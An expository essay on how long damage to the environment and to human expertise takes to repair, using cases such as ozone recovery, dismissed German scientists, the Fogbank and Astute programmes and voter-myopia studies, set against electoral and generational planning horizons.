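# When repair takes longer than governments and generations plan for

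## What it means to call damage irreversible in practice

Some damage, such as the thinning of the ozone layer, takes decades to repair. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light from the sun. By the late 1980s, scientists had shown that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying so much ozone that a hole opened over Antarctica every spring. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of these gases, and later amendments phased it out. But the gases already in the air leave it slowly. In their 2022 assessment, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme expected Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066 if countries kept their policies in place.

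The Antarctic ozone layer is expected to recover around 2066, 79 years after the Montreal Protocol was signed. Ronald Reagan, whose government signed the treaty for the United States, left office sixteen months after it was signed. Americans will have held twenty presidential elections between the signing and the expected recovery. Someone who was eighteen in 1987 would be 97 by then, so hardly anyone who was voting or in government when the repair began will live to see it finished.

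If repair takes longer than governments plan for, that may not matter much as long as later governments continue the work. But if they give up halfway, or if the long wait deters people from starting, repairable damage remains. This problem comes up most often in environmental science and law, which provide most of the available definitions of irreversible damage. It applies equally to a society's capacity, meaning what the society can do because of its people's skills, its organisations' know-how and its citizens' trust. That includes skills people lose once they hand the work over to AI.

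### No return at all, or no return in time

Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) distinguish two senses of "irreversible", categorical and relative, in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*. A change is categorically irreversible when nothing could bring the old state back; the usual example is the extinction of a species. A change is relatively irreversible when the old state could come back, but not within a period that matters to the people concerned. What counts as categorically irreversible depends partly on technology, since proponents of "de-extinction" claim that they will be able to undo even extinction.

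Climate researchers often use "irreversible" in the relative sense. Global Tipping Points' *Irreversibility and permanence of change* (2023), part of an international report on abrupt shifts in the Earth system, describes many such shifts as irreversible "on timescales that are relevant for decision makers today". If the Amazon rainforest turned into something like savannah, it would have no viable way to recover for several centuries, even if temperatures fell back to current levels. The loss of Greenland's ice sheet is technically reversible, but new ice would build up far more slowly than the present ice is disappearing, and only if the world cooled to below its pre-industrial temperature.

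Anyone who uses the relative sense has to choose a length of time. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, includes that choice in its definition. Its glossary, *Annex VII* (2021), defines a disturbed state as irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery from it takes "substantially longer than the time scale of interest".

Under this definition, damage is irreversible only relative to a timescale, T, that someone has to choose. For the Antarctic ozone hole, the recovery time R is about 79 years, counting from the treaty. The hole is therefore irreversible if T is five years, but not if T is a thousand. If T is fifty, the answer depends on whether 79 years is "substantially" longer, a term the glossary doesn't quantify.

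The IPCC has not always made the comparison this way. In the previous assessment's glossary, which Buhr and colleagues set beside the current one, the yardstick was the time the system had taken to reach the disturbed state. The difference is easy to miss and can flip the verdict. Suppose a builder ruins a meadow in one year and the meadow needs thirty to recover by itself. Thirty years is much longer than one, so on the older wording the damage is irreversible. On the newer wording it depends on T: irreversible for a council thinking five years ahead, reversible for a land trust thinking a century ahead. (The older glossary also named centuries to millennia as its time scale of interest, which muddies the contrast somewhat.)

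Both IPCC wordings count only recovery through natural processes. That works well enough for the ozone layer, because once factories stop making CFCs, the rest of the recovery happens through natural chemical reactions. CFC-11, for example, leaves the atmosphere only through light-driven reactions in the stratosphere, according to the IPCC glossary. The wordings fit hospitals and school systems badly, because when people in a profession lose a skill, someone has to teach it again.

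Buhr and colleagues reviewed natural-science articles on environmental change caused by people. They read 996 articles in full and found 91, published between 1997 and 2023, in which irreversibility or reversibility was important to the argument. Of those 91, 68 (74.7%) defined neither term. If these 68 resemble the set as a whole, the undefined term was a main category of the research in more than half of them.

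The figure is less worrying than it sounds, because an article can lack a definition and still make its time scale clear. Of the 91 articles, 54.9% placed the change on a scale of decades, centuries or millennia. The 18.7% in which the time scale was missing, unclear or left to phrases such as "on human timescales" are more troubling. Ecologists were vaguer about time than climate scientists. The review left out work centred on human well-being and on combined social and ecological systems, so it doesn't show how social scientists use the words.

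Loose use of "irreversible" has consequences outside the journals, since 27.5% of the literature contained warnings or signals of urgency. A reader of such a warning may well take "irreversible loss" to mean permanent loss when the writer meant a loss lasting a few decades. Researchers and land managers can also misunderstand each other because, according to the review, researchers may have centuries in mind when they call a change reversible, while managers think in years and decades.

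### Where regulators put the line

Regulators have to decide on projects, so they cannot leave the time scale open indefinitely. Some have specified it in numbers, and others have described it only with adjectives.

Ireland uses numbers to classify how long environmental damage lasts. Applicants for large projects may have to submit an environmental impact assessment report, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues guidelines on what to include. It first published them in 2002, and its 2022 edition replaced all earlier versions. Cork City Council's *Strategic Environmental Assessment Report*, which follows the 2002 edition among other guidance, sorts effects by how long they are likely to last before the damaged resource or feature recovers or is replaced.

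| Label | Expected duration of the effect |
|---|---|
| Temporary | Up to 1 year |
| Short-term | 1 to 7 years |
| Medium-term | 7 to 15 years |
| Long-term | 15 to 60 years |
| Permanent | Beyond the long-term band |

In the last row, "permanent" begins at sixty years, although the word suggests damage that never ends. A planner who applied these bands to the Antarctic ozone hole would have to call it permanent, even though scientists have a date for its recovery. Nothing in particular happens to a bog or a river in year sixty, but the fixed threshold means that two assessors with the same forecast will use the same word.

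English planning policy defines irreplaceable habitat partly by how long it would take to restore, but neither its long-standing definition nor the current guidance gives a number of years. The long-standing definition, as reproduced in Town Planning Expert's *Irreplaceable habitat*, covers habitats that, once lost, people could restore or replace only with great technical difficulty or after "a very significant time", taking into account their age, uniqueness, species diversity and rarity. The current government guidance, *How to treat irreplaceable habitat for biodiversity net gain*, similarly describes habitat that people cannot create, or whose normal ecological function would take "a very long time" to restore.

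The regulations that Defra (2024), the UK's environment department, issued for this purpose give a list of habitats instead of a number. The list includes blanket bog, lowland fens, limestone pavements, coastal sand dunes and ancient woodland, which is land continuously wooded since at least 1600. The date sets a minimum age for existing woodland but doesn't directly show how long a replacement would take. A wood planted in 2026 would reach the age of today's youngest ancient woodland around 2450.

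The list in English policy also mixes the two senses of irreversible. It includes limestone pavements, which glaciers scraped bare during the last ice age and no planting scheme can recreate, and fens, which people can at least try to restore. The distinction may make little difference to a developer who wants to build on such a site.

International lawyers faced the same choice between numbers and adjectives when they drafted a crime of ecocide, the mass destruction of nature. The Stop Ecocide Foundation's *Commentary and Core Text* (2021) contains a proposal by twelve lawyers, convened by the foundation, to add the crime to the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court. A prosecutor would have to show that someone acted unlawfully or wantonly, knowing that the act was substantially likely to cause damage that was severe and either widespread or long-term.

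The panel therefore had to define "long-term", and it had two precedents from the law of war. The 1976 convention against manipulating the environment as a weapon uses the term "long-lasting", which the disarmament committee took to mean several months or a season. In the background papers to a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, "long-term" means decades. The panel thought a season was probably too short, decades potentially too long, and both somewhat arbitrary. It defined long-term damage as damage that is irreversible or that "cannot be redressed through natural recovery within a reasonable period of time".

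According to the panel's commentary, what counts as a reasonable period depends on the circumstances of each case. This gives courts no fixed rule, but it lets them treat a coral reef differently from a hayfield. The drafters kept the word "irreversible" for damage that can never be repaired, and gave damage that is slow to recover the same legal weight. They also made clear that a prosecutor need not wait for the reasonable period to run out, so a court would have to rely on a forecast of recovery, as an Irish planner does.

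### Restoration time and the horizons

Slow repair can be compared with the time that governments and voters have by measuring its restoration time, which runs from the start of serious repair until a lost function is back at an agreed level. For ozone the agreed level is that of 1980, and a less demanding target would bring the date forward. Restoration time excludes any delay before repair starts. If a factory poisons a lake in year 0, the owners begin cleaning it in year 20 and the fish return in year 50, the restoration time is thirty years, although the damage lasted fifty. Unlike the recovery time in the IPCC glossary, restoration time includes whatever people do to help, so it can describe a school system as easily as a lake.

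The other side of the comparison is the planning horizon, which is how far ahead the expected results of an action still influence the person or body deciding on it. A forester may have a horizon of eighty years and a shopkeeper one of eighteen months. A planning horizon describes how people actually decide, which may differ from how far ahead they ought to look. Two horizons matter most for public repair.

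The electoral horizon extends to the next election or two, usually two to ten years away. Members of the US House of Representatives serve two-year terms, American presidents and members of the German Bundestag four, French presidents five, and US senators six. A British Parliament can last at most five years. The two-year figure is one House term, and the ten-year figure is two French presidential terms or two full British Parliaments.

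The English planning system, which protects woods that have stood since 1600, is another example of this horizon. On 17 August 2026, the government published a new National Planning Policy Framework, which guides planning decisions across England (*Creating a clear, rules-based planning system*, 2026). According to *The new National Planning Policy Framework is here*, a briefing by the planning consultancy Bell Cornwell, the framework's stated aim is to help deliver 1.5 million homes "during this Parliament", which must end by 2029.

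Environmental scientists sometimes use "political horizon" to mean a period far longer than the electoral horizon. Buhr and colleagues cite two influential studies of climate tipping points that set a "political time horizon" of decades, up to a hundred years, and an "ethical time horizon" of 1,000 or 10,000 years. A century is ten times the upper end of the electoral horizon, so a change that counts as reversible on the scientists' political horizon may not be reversed until long after the next two elections.

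The generational horizon is the 25 to 30 years in which most office-holders and teachers, and many voters, are replaced. It is roughly the age gap between parents and their children. If teachers work for forty years and people vote from eighteen to about eighty, with equal numbers at every age in both groups, 63% to 75% of teachers and 40% to 48% of voters will be replaced in that time. These are rough estimates, since real populations are less evenly distributed. Politicians usually leave office much sooner than teachers retire.

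Antarctic ozone has a restoration time of 79 years, which is at least seven times the electoral horizon and between two and three times the generational horizon, so the damage is irreversible in the relative sense on either scale. Yet few people would call the ozone hole practically irreversible, which would mean that people could repair it in principle but, under realistic political and social conditions, are not expected to. Practical irreversibility is a forecast about what people will do, and whether a restoration time longer than a planning horizon is good enough evidence for that forecast is open to dispute. For ozone the forecast has so far been favourable. The treaty has lasted longer than every government that signed it in 1987, and the recovery date of 2066 assumes that their successors will keep to it.

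## What determines how long restoration takes

The ozone layer's recovery depends on how quickly chemical processes remove CFC-11 from the atmosphere, which nobody can speed up. How quickly a university or shipyard recovers depends on what it has lost. A government can usually replace lost buildings sooner by paying for more builders. It can also pay for more surgeons, but training limits how quickly they can be replaced, because each one needs years of study and practice supervised by an experienced surgeon.

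This is hard to check against real disasters because most kill people and destroy property in the same places at the same time. German science between 1933 and 1945 is an exception. The Nazi government drove out many scientists, and several years later Allied bombers destroyed many laboratories, but the two losses were distributed very differently across departments.

### People and buildings in German science

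Waldinger (2012), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, used these events to compare the two kinds of loss. The dismissals began in April 1933, when a new law removed Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included professors. By 1940, German and Austrian universities had dismissed 15.0% of their physicists, 14.1% of their chemists and 18.7% of their mathematicians. Losses could vary widely between departments in the same university. Heidelberg lost 60% of its mathematicians and almost 10% of its chemists, but no physicists.

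The bombing was also uneven because the Allies aimed so poorly that chance largely decided which buildings burned. They never listed universities as targets, but they attacked city centres. Most of the damage to science departments came in 1944 and 1945.

Waldinger measured the loss of people by counting the scientists each department had dismissed. His main source was a 1937 list of displaced scholars, which a relief organisation had compiled to help them find posts abroad. He measured the loss of buildings using university archives. Institutes had often written detailed damage reports when they applied for money and materials to rebuild, and he used these to work out the percentage of each department's buildings that bombs had destroyed. Some reports described the damage only in words, which he converted into percentages by a fixed rule.

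He measured a department's output by the number of papers its scientists published in leading journals over about five years. He did this at seven dates between 1926 and 1980, for 105 departments of physics, chemistry and mathematics at 35 universities. He then compared changes in output between departments that had lost a lot and those that had lost little or nothing.

Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10% of its buildings lowered it by 0.05. If output followed a bell curve, a department in the middle would drop to about the 42nd percentile after losing 10% of its scientists and to the 48th after losing 10% of its buildings. The average department had about ten scientists, so 10% was one person.

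The effects of dismissing scientists also lasted much longer than those of bombing. By 1961, the bombed departments were level with the others. By 1970 they were slightly ahead, perhaps because rebuilding had given them better facilities, although that advantage was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis. The departments that had dismissed scientists were still behind in 1980, almost fifty years after most of the dismissals. Waldinger's data end there, so they don't show whether or when those departments caught up.

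If repair began in 1945, the bombed departments took at most 16 years to recover, and the departments that had lost scientists took more than 35. Recovery from the bombing may have taken longer than the electoral horizon of two to ten years, but it took well under a generation. Recovery from the loss of scientists took longer than the generational horizon of 25 to 30 years.

The bombing may have done more harm than the figure of 0.05 suggests, because a department that lost its building could borrow rooms from another department, though it could not replace lost scientists that way. When Waldinger measured the damage across all of a university's science departments, a 10% loss of buildings lowered output in 1950 by 0.11 standard deviations. When he used a second set of records to correct for errors in the damage reports, the effect was 0.13 in 1950 and still 0.11 in 1961. These figures are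 more than half the size of the effect of losing people, so the four-to-one ratio in the main results is fragile. The difference in how long the losses lasted is much more robust, because on every measure the bombed departments had recovered by 1970. Earlier research that Waldinger cites found that bombed cities also recovered fairly quickly.

The loss of people lasted so long partly because many of those dismissed were leading scientists. The 15% of physicists who lost their posts had received 64% of the citations to physics papers published before 1933. Eleven of the dismissed scientists had won or would later win a Nobel Prize, including Albert Einstein, Max Born and Erwin Schrödinger. Losing one scientist from the top 5% lowered a department's long-run output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, compared with about 0.2 for losing any one scientist.

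Most of the dismissed scientists would have retired by 1980 anyway, so the papers that the stars among them would have written cannot explain why the gap was still there that year. Some departments stayed smaller, but that explains only part of the decline. Waldinger found that the main reason was weaker hiring: the departments took on less accomplished scientists from then on, especially after losing their best people. The journal version, *Bombs, brains, and science* (2016), explains that stars are key to attracting other successful scientists. A department that loses one may fill the post within a year or two and still be less able to attract good candidates for later openings.

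Waldinger estimates that the dismissals reduced the affected departments' output in leading journals by 9,576 papers between 1933 and 1980, or about a third. That is roughly eight times the 1,181 papers that the dismissed scientists produced. Bombing reduced output by 1,028 papers in the departments it hit. The figure for the dismissals may overstate the loss to the two countries, though. A talented physicist who turned down a depleted department may have gone to another German university, which would then have gained what the first department lost.

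### When money cannot replace equipment

Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) show in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production* that it is too simple to conclude from these results that physical losses do little lasting harm and human losses do a lot. They collected about a hundred fires, floods, crimes and other incidents that had damaged research laboratories in Europe and North America, excluding any in which people were hurt. They matched each of the 244 scientists who ran the damaged laboratories with a similar scientist at another institution.

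After the disaster, the affected scientists published 16% fewer papers than their counterparts, or 18% fewer when papers are weighted by impact. On average, they showed no sign of recovery twenty years later. Although no colleague had died or left because of the disaster, their output stayed lower for longer than the bombed German departments took to recover.

Baruffaldi and Gaessler explain this by dividing equipment into two kinds. Generic equipment, such as a microscope or a freezer, can be bought. Scientists make specialised equipment, such as a home-built instrument or a collection of specimens, for their own research. In January 2002, a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, destroyed equipment and materials that the university valued at four million dollars. One scientist's most devastating loss was a set of genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop and might take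 as long to replace.

Scientists who had lost only generic equipment published less for two years at most. Those who had lost specialised equipment suffered a lasting drop. Baruffaldi and Gaessler describe the difference with a simple model, in which a scientist builds up specialised equipment at the rate

growth of specialised equipment = i × G

Here G is the stock of generic equipment and i is the share of working time, between 0 and 1, that the scientist spends on building. A grant or an insurance payment can restore G within months, but it cannot raise i above 1, and rebuilding takes time away from producing results. Meanwhile the research topic ages, and by the time a geneticist has bred the strains again, other people may have answered the questions those strains were meant for.

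The model also suggests that a loss should matter less if the equipment was already out of date, because its destruction may free a scientist to move on to something better. This fits Baruffaldi and Gaessler's finding that in older laboratories, scientists who had lost specialised equipment changed their research topics the most and did recover. Baruffaldi and Gaessler caution that people who run older laboratories also tend to be more senior, with more money and more collaborators, which may have helped them.

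This seems to conflict with the evidence from the bombed departments, because the fires of 1944 and 1945 also destroyed specialised things, including manuscripts and the private libraries that professors had assembled over their careers. Baruffaldi and Gaessler point out that they followed individual scientists, while Waldinger followed departments. A professor whose life's work has burned may never catch up, but the department can renovate the building and, when the professor retires, appoint someone who never needed those papers. So a physical loss may set individuals back far more than an institution that can replace its staff. For any loss, human or physical, it is useful to ask whether a replacement can be bought or someone has to spend years making it.

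### Industrial know-how, lost and remade

For some industrial products, the equipment and the people who knew how to use it disappeared together. One example is Fogbank, a material in the W76 nuclear warhead, which American submarines carry. The United States made Fogbank in the 1980s, stopped in the 1990s, and later dismantled the facilities, apart from a small pilot plant. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, started a programme to extend the life of the W76 and needed Fogbank again.

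GAO, which audits for the US Congress, reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that NNSA no longer knew how to make Fogbank. The agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all its production experts had retired or left. NNSA recognised the danger and planned a new plant that would open in March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process. It also considered an easier substitute but dropped the idea, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. In its own review of an earlier warhead programme, NNSA had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

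The plant opened about a year late. It was the first new manufacturing facility on its Tennessee site in thirty years, so the people in charge were out of practice at building such plants as well as at making Fogbank. In March 2007, NNSA discovered problems with the final batches of the material. An emergency effort to fix them failed, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. The problems cost $69 million, including $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop the substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant and its technicians ready while they waited.

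People disagreed about what had gone wrong. Some journalists took the delay as proof that nuclear expertise was disappearing with Cold War scientists. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, replied that the auditors had shown bad management, not a lack of expertise. Officials may also have had a motive for dwelling on the problem. Lewis (2008), who writes about nuclear weapons, remarked that officials had been happy to mention Fogbank when it might help them get money for a new warhead.

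The auditors' account supports both explanations. NNSA needed time to relearn the process because it had lost the knowledge, and it then wasted half of that time by opening the plant late. GAO noted that the plant's one-year delay almost exactly matched the programme's.

NNSA managed to make Fogbank again. The agency described the new material as at least as good as the original, in answers reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Restoration took about eight years if counted from the start of the programme in 2000 to the first refurbished warhead, and much of that time was spent planning and building. That is fairly quick for a process that almost nobody still knew how to run.

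Britain had more trouble with submarines. The shipyard at Barrow, in north-west England, had built all but three of the country's first 26 nuclear submarines. Because one class followed another, designers could learn on one project and lead the next. *Learning from Experience* (2011), a study by the American research organisation RAND for Britain's Ministry of Defence, describes how Britain lost this continuity. After the Cold War ended, the ministry dropped its plans for an ambitious new submarine and started again with a cheaper one, which became the Astute class. Design work began in earnest in 1997, almost twenty years after the design of the previous class, the Vanguard.

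By then, the yard's workforce had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. The yard had stayed in business by building surface ships, which kept some people employed but gave them little practice in designing submarines. The ministry was losing expertise too. It cut its team overseeing the Vanguard boats at the yard from about fifty people to four.

By August 2002, the Astute programme was more than three years late. In a new 2003 contract, the ministry added about £430 million, and the builder, BAE Systems, agreed to absorb about £250 million of the overrun. By 2009, the expected cost was £1.35 billion (53%) above the original contract price, and the first boat was 57 months late. HMS Astute joined the navy in August 2010, thirteen years after the ministry signed the original contract.

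RAND called the gap a big contributor to these problems but found many others. The company that won the contract had never designed a submarine, and the designers were using unfamiliar software. The ministry paid partly by the length of pipe and cable installed, so the yard put them in before the design was finished and later had to rip them out. The £1.35 billion is therefore closer to an upper limit on what the gap cost under that contract than to an estimate of it. RAND criticized the ministry for failing to anticipate the effects of the gap or budget for rebuilding the skills, but it did not argue that governments should avoid such gaps whatever the cost.

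### How many teachers are left

Barrow still had thousands of workers and got help from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder. A profession that loses nearly all its members is in a much worse position.

A training pipeline is the sequence of study, junior posts and supervised practice that produces experts. Suppose a country needs 100 experts, training one takes ten years, and each expert can train one successor at a time. If 50 remain, they can train the missing 50 in ten years. If only 10 remain, the country has 20 experts after ten years, 40 after twenty and 80 after thirty. It reaches 100 after forty years.

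| Experts left, out of 100 | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years | Back to full strength after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 years |
| 25 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 20 years |
| 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 40 years |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 70 years |

If f is the fraction of experts who remain, restoration takes log₂(1/f) ten-year training rounds, rounded up to a whole number. Each halving of the number of remaining experts adds ten years. If half remain, restoration takes ten years, which is at the far edge of the electoral horizon. If fewer than an eighth remain, it takes at least forty years, well past the generational horizon, only because fewer teachers are left.

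Money can help by allowing each expert to teach more people. With three trainees per expert, the number of experts quadruples in each round, and a country with ten experts left needs twenty years instead of forty. But money can't shorten restoration to less than ten years, because training each expert takes that long. Larger classes may also produce worse experts, especially in work that people learn by doing it alongside an expert.

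Retirement makes restoration take longer. When a profession has stopped recruiting, the people who remain are mostly old. If they all retire at the end of the first round of training, that round only replaces them, and restoration takes twenty years instead of ten when half remain, and fifty instead of forty when a tenth remain. If they retire before their trainees have finished, nobody is left to teach, and the country has to bring in teachers from abroad or work out the skill again.

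The German departments took far longer to recover than this arithmetic suggests. A department that lost 15% of its scientists should have recovered after one round. Yet the affected departments still lagged in 1980, even though German and Austrian universities employed many more scientists by then than before the war. The calculation uses only the number of scientists and assumes that every successor is as good as the teacher. That assumption fails in fields where the best scientists attract the next good ones, so for those fields the calculation gives a minimum recovery time.

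Fogbank production, by contrast, resumed within a decade, even though hardly any of the original experts were left. NNSA still had a pilot plant to practise on and scientists in related fields to consult, and it could test whether each batch was usable. People can rediscover a single process by trial and error, but a whole profession is much harder to rediscover because a mistake may take years to show and the test of success is less clear.

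A government can also avoid some of this by keeping its experts at work, as Britain did after its experience with the Astute. When a defence review in 2010 postponed the next class of submarines until 2028, the ministry slowed the Astute programme, partly to save money in the short term and partly to keep the yard from running out of submarines to build. According to the National Audit Office's *The Major Projects Report 2011* (2011), this added £200 million to the forecast cost and delayed the boats by an average of 28 months. The added cost was much less than the £1.35 billion overrun that followed the first gap, though nobody can say what a second gap would have cost.

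## How far ahead voters and governments look

Keeping a shipyard's designers in practice costs money now and brings benefits years later, when other ministers will probably be in charge. As with most slow repair, the government that starts the work takes the blame for the cost, and a later one may get the credit. Political scientists have often concluded that voters lead democracies to put off such work. But when Jacobs and Matthews (2008) reviewed decades of public opinion research in *Does Timing Matter?*, they found almost nothing on whether voters mind how long a policy takes to bring benefits.

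### Votes for relief, none for preparation

Natural disasters offer one way to check how far ahead voters look, because a government can spend money on them before or after they happen. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) matched federal spending and disaster damage in each US county with its vote for the president's party at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, paid after a disaster to people such as farmers who had lost their crops, from preparedness, which was money spent in advance on flood control, earthquake planning or training for firefighters. They compared each county with itself over time, so the result could not come from some counties always flooding or always voting Republican.

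Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect.

Yet spending on preparedness prevented far more damage than it cost. Healy and Malhotra counted the three years before each election as one cycle, and disasters did an average of about $47 billion of damage in the cycles before the 1996, 2000 and 2004 elections. They estimated that spending 1% more on preparedness over the previous two cycles, or about $6.7 million, cut that damage by 0.105%, or $49.4 million. Each extra dollar therefore prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single cycle. Flood defences keep working after that, so Healy and Malhotra added the later savings, assuming that defences lose 6% of their value each year and that the money could have earned 4%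 elsewhere. This brought the total to about $15 for each dollar spent.

Those figures are imprecise. Given the standard error, the single-cycle return could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. The figures are also averages, so the next dollar would have prevented less if the government had already paid for the most urgent projects. Even the low end of the range would make preparedness a good investment, but the government spent little on it. From 1985 to 2004, it spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion a year on relief.

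It is tempting to conclude that voters can't see past the next election. Healy and Malhotra tested this and found little support for it. Relief paid in the year before an election won about as many votes as relief paid over three years. Voters also ignored preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, when the president could easily have claimed the credit. Healy and Malhotra still call voters myopic, but they mean that voters seem unwilling to spend money on disasters that haven't happened yet. (Their test compared spending dates only a couple of years apart, so it can't show how voters feel about benefits that are decades away.)

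Relief won votes only when the government paid it directly to individuals. Relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, won no more votes than preparedness spending did. Almost no preparedness money goes to individuals, so the data can't show whether voters would reward it if it did. Making repair faster might not solve the problem, because nobody gets a cheque when a training pipeline recovers, and voters might not reward a government for that recovery even if it took only two years.

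Voters may also have known nothing about the spending, and county election results don't record what they had heard. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a brief on research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, describes voters as more interested in paying for preparedness than legislators assume.

That interest can fade quickly. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. Many of them lived far from the levees the money was for. In New Orleans, 30% of residents surveyed in late 2006 put repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there ranked flood and hurricane protection as their top concern. The questions in the two surveys differed slightly, but that can hardly explain so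 large a drop.

### Judging a term by its last year

A government halfway through a long repair has to ask voters to judge it on progress so far, so it matters how far back voters look as well as how far ahead. In American presidential elections, they look back about a year. The incumbent party does well if the economy is growing in the election year, and growth earlier in the term makes little difference.

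Healy and Lenz (2014), in *Substituting the End for the Whole*, asked voters how they judged a president's economic record. Voters said they weighed all four years about equally, with only a little extra weight on the most recent. In practice, they relied mostly on the election-year economy without realizing it.

Healy and Lenz then ran more than two dozen studies to find out why. In one, they showed people graphs of the economy during Jimmy Carter's term and Bill Clinton's first term, without naming the presidents. The economy grew more in total under Carter, and incomes were higher throughout, but people consistently rated Clinton's economy better because it ended well. When Healy and Lenz gave people the figure for total growth, the preference for the final year disappeared.

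They blame how governments and journalists report the economy. People hear figures for the latest quarter or year and seldom for the whole term, so they use the recent figures even though they want the whole-term ones. Other voters may have somewhat longer memories. In a study of 595 elections in 70 countries between 1960 and 2020, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2024) found that voters also remember the best year of a government's term, and that growth in that year affected the vote more than growth in the election year.

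Slow repair has no single year that stands out to voters. Suppose a country that has lost half its nurses regains 2% of the original number each year. Each year's gain would be minor news, and only a running total would show that a government had restored 8% in four years. Publishing that total costs little, and in experiments by Healy and Lenz, that kind of information helped people judge a whole term. But Healy and Lenz gave it directly to people who were paying attention, which most governments can't do during an election campaign.

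### Impatience or doubt

Jacobs and Matthews studied how voters respond when they know that a benefit is years away. In February 2008, they surveyed 1,067 American adults about Social Security, the public pension system, which is funded by a dedicated tax on wages and was heading for a shortfall. Each person read about a plan for a small tax rise and benefit cut now that would avoid much larger ones later. Jacobs and Matthews randomly assigned each person a version in which the trouble would arrive in 5, 10 or 40 years.

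Most people disliked the plan, no matter when its benefit would arrive. Average support was 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Support was 0.10 lower when the benefit was 40 years away than when it was 5 years away, about the same difference a university degree made. About half of the drop came between 5 and 10 years, and the further drop from 10 to 40 years was not statistically significant. People also didn't entirely believe what they had read. When Jacobs and Matthews asked those in the 40-year group when the system would run into trouble, the median answer was 20 years.

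Economists usually attribute such results to impatience, meaning that people care less about benefits that come later. Jacobs and Matthews proposed instead that voters doubt the benefits will arrive. Politicians could divert money from a fund at any time during the forty years it takes to build up, so even a patient voter might sensibly refuse to pay into it. If doubt is the reason, a long delay should deter people who distrust the government much more than people who trust it.

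Among people who thought the government wastes a lot of tax money, willingness to pay for the plan was 18 points out of 100 lower when the benefit was 40 years away than when it was 5 years away. The delay made no detectable difference among people who trusted government spending more.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Jacobs and Matthews couldn't assign trust at random, so the trusting people may have been more patient for some other reason. They tried to vary confidence in the plan by telling a random subset of people that experts agreed it would work, but this barely changed their confidence. They also asked three questions about trust, and only the one about wasting money gave the expected result. The 18-point figure comes from one measure of support, among people who weren't told that experts agreed. With this many possible comparisons, a pattern can appear by chance, although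 the question about waste is the one that best fits their theory.

The published version, *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), added a second round of interviews and again found that voters doubted that long-term policies would work and that politicians would stick to them. There was little evidence of impatience. Later experiments partly addressed the problem of random assignment. *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2017) varied the institutions that would carry out a policy instead of trying to change how people felt about government in general. Support for public investment rose when the institutions made the benefits more believable. According to Jacobs, taxpayers want "ironclad assurances" that officials will do what they promise with the money.

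If selfishness were the main cause, voters should lose interest in benefits that arrive after they die. Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, tested this in Britain in April 2023 with 2,405 people in three age groups. Each person chose eight times between two imaginary policies that would save British lives. The policies varied at random in cost, the number of lives saved and how long the benefits took to arrive, from 10 to 100 years.

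People preferred policies that paid off sooner. Among those aged 55 and over, a policy was 19 percentage points less likely to be chosen if it paid off in 50 years instead of 10, and 32 points less likely if it paid off in 100. But support did not fall especially sharply when the benefits moved beyond people's own lifetimes. People aged 20 to 34 could expect to be alive in 50 years but probably not in 65, yet they were only 4 points less likely to choose a policy that paid off in 65 years instead of 50. Moving the benefits from 65 years to 100 lowered support by another 12 points, although they would probably be dead by either date. Parents and left-wing voters were no more patient than anyone else.

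The number of lives saved mattered far more to people in the survey than when they were saved. They much preferred a policy that saved 100,000 lives long after their own deaths to one that saved 500 while they were alive. In principle, then, voters are willing to pay for repair they won't live to see if it achieves enough, though nobody in the survey had to pay anything.

Barnfield thinks that doubt is the likeliest remaining explanation, but he didn't test for it. Other evidence is mixed. In a Japanese experiment by Sparkman and colleagues, which Barnfield cites, support fell steadily with delays of up to 50 years, which fits either doubt or impatience. In Finland in 2019, people who distrusted politicians minded delay no more than people who trusted them, which counts against doubt as the main cause. But in *Measuring time preferences in large surveys*, a careful measure of individual patience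 predicted support for a delayed local investment but not for more complicated long-term policies. If impatience drove opinion on those policies, patient people should have liked them more.

The evidence against selfishness as an explanation is therefore stronger than the evidence for doubt. If doubt turns out to be a large part of the reason, governments can do much more about it than they can about impatience, for instance by putting the money where their successors can't easily reach it.

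### Budgets, ministers and elections

Politicians respond to what they think voters want. Barnfield cites a three-year study by Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas, which found that politicians put short-term considerations first when they believe that citizens want them to. A politician who wrongly thinks that voters are impatient will therefore still put the short term first.

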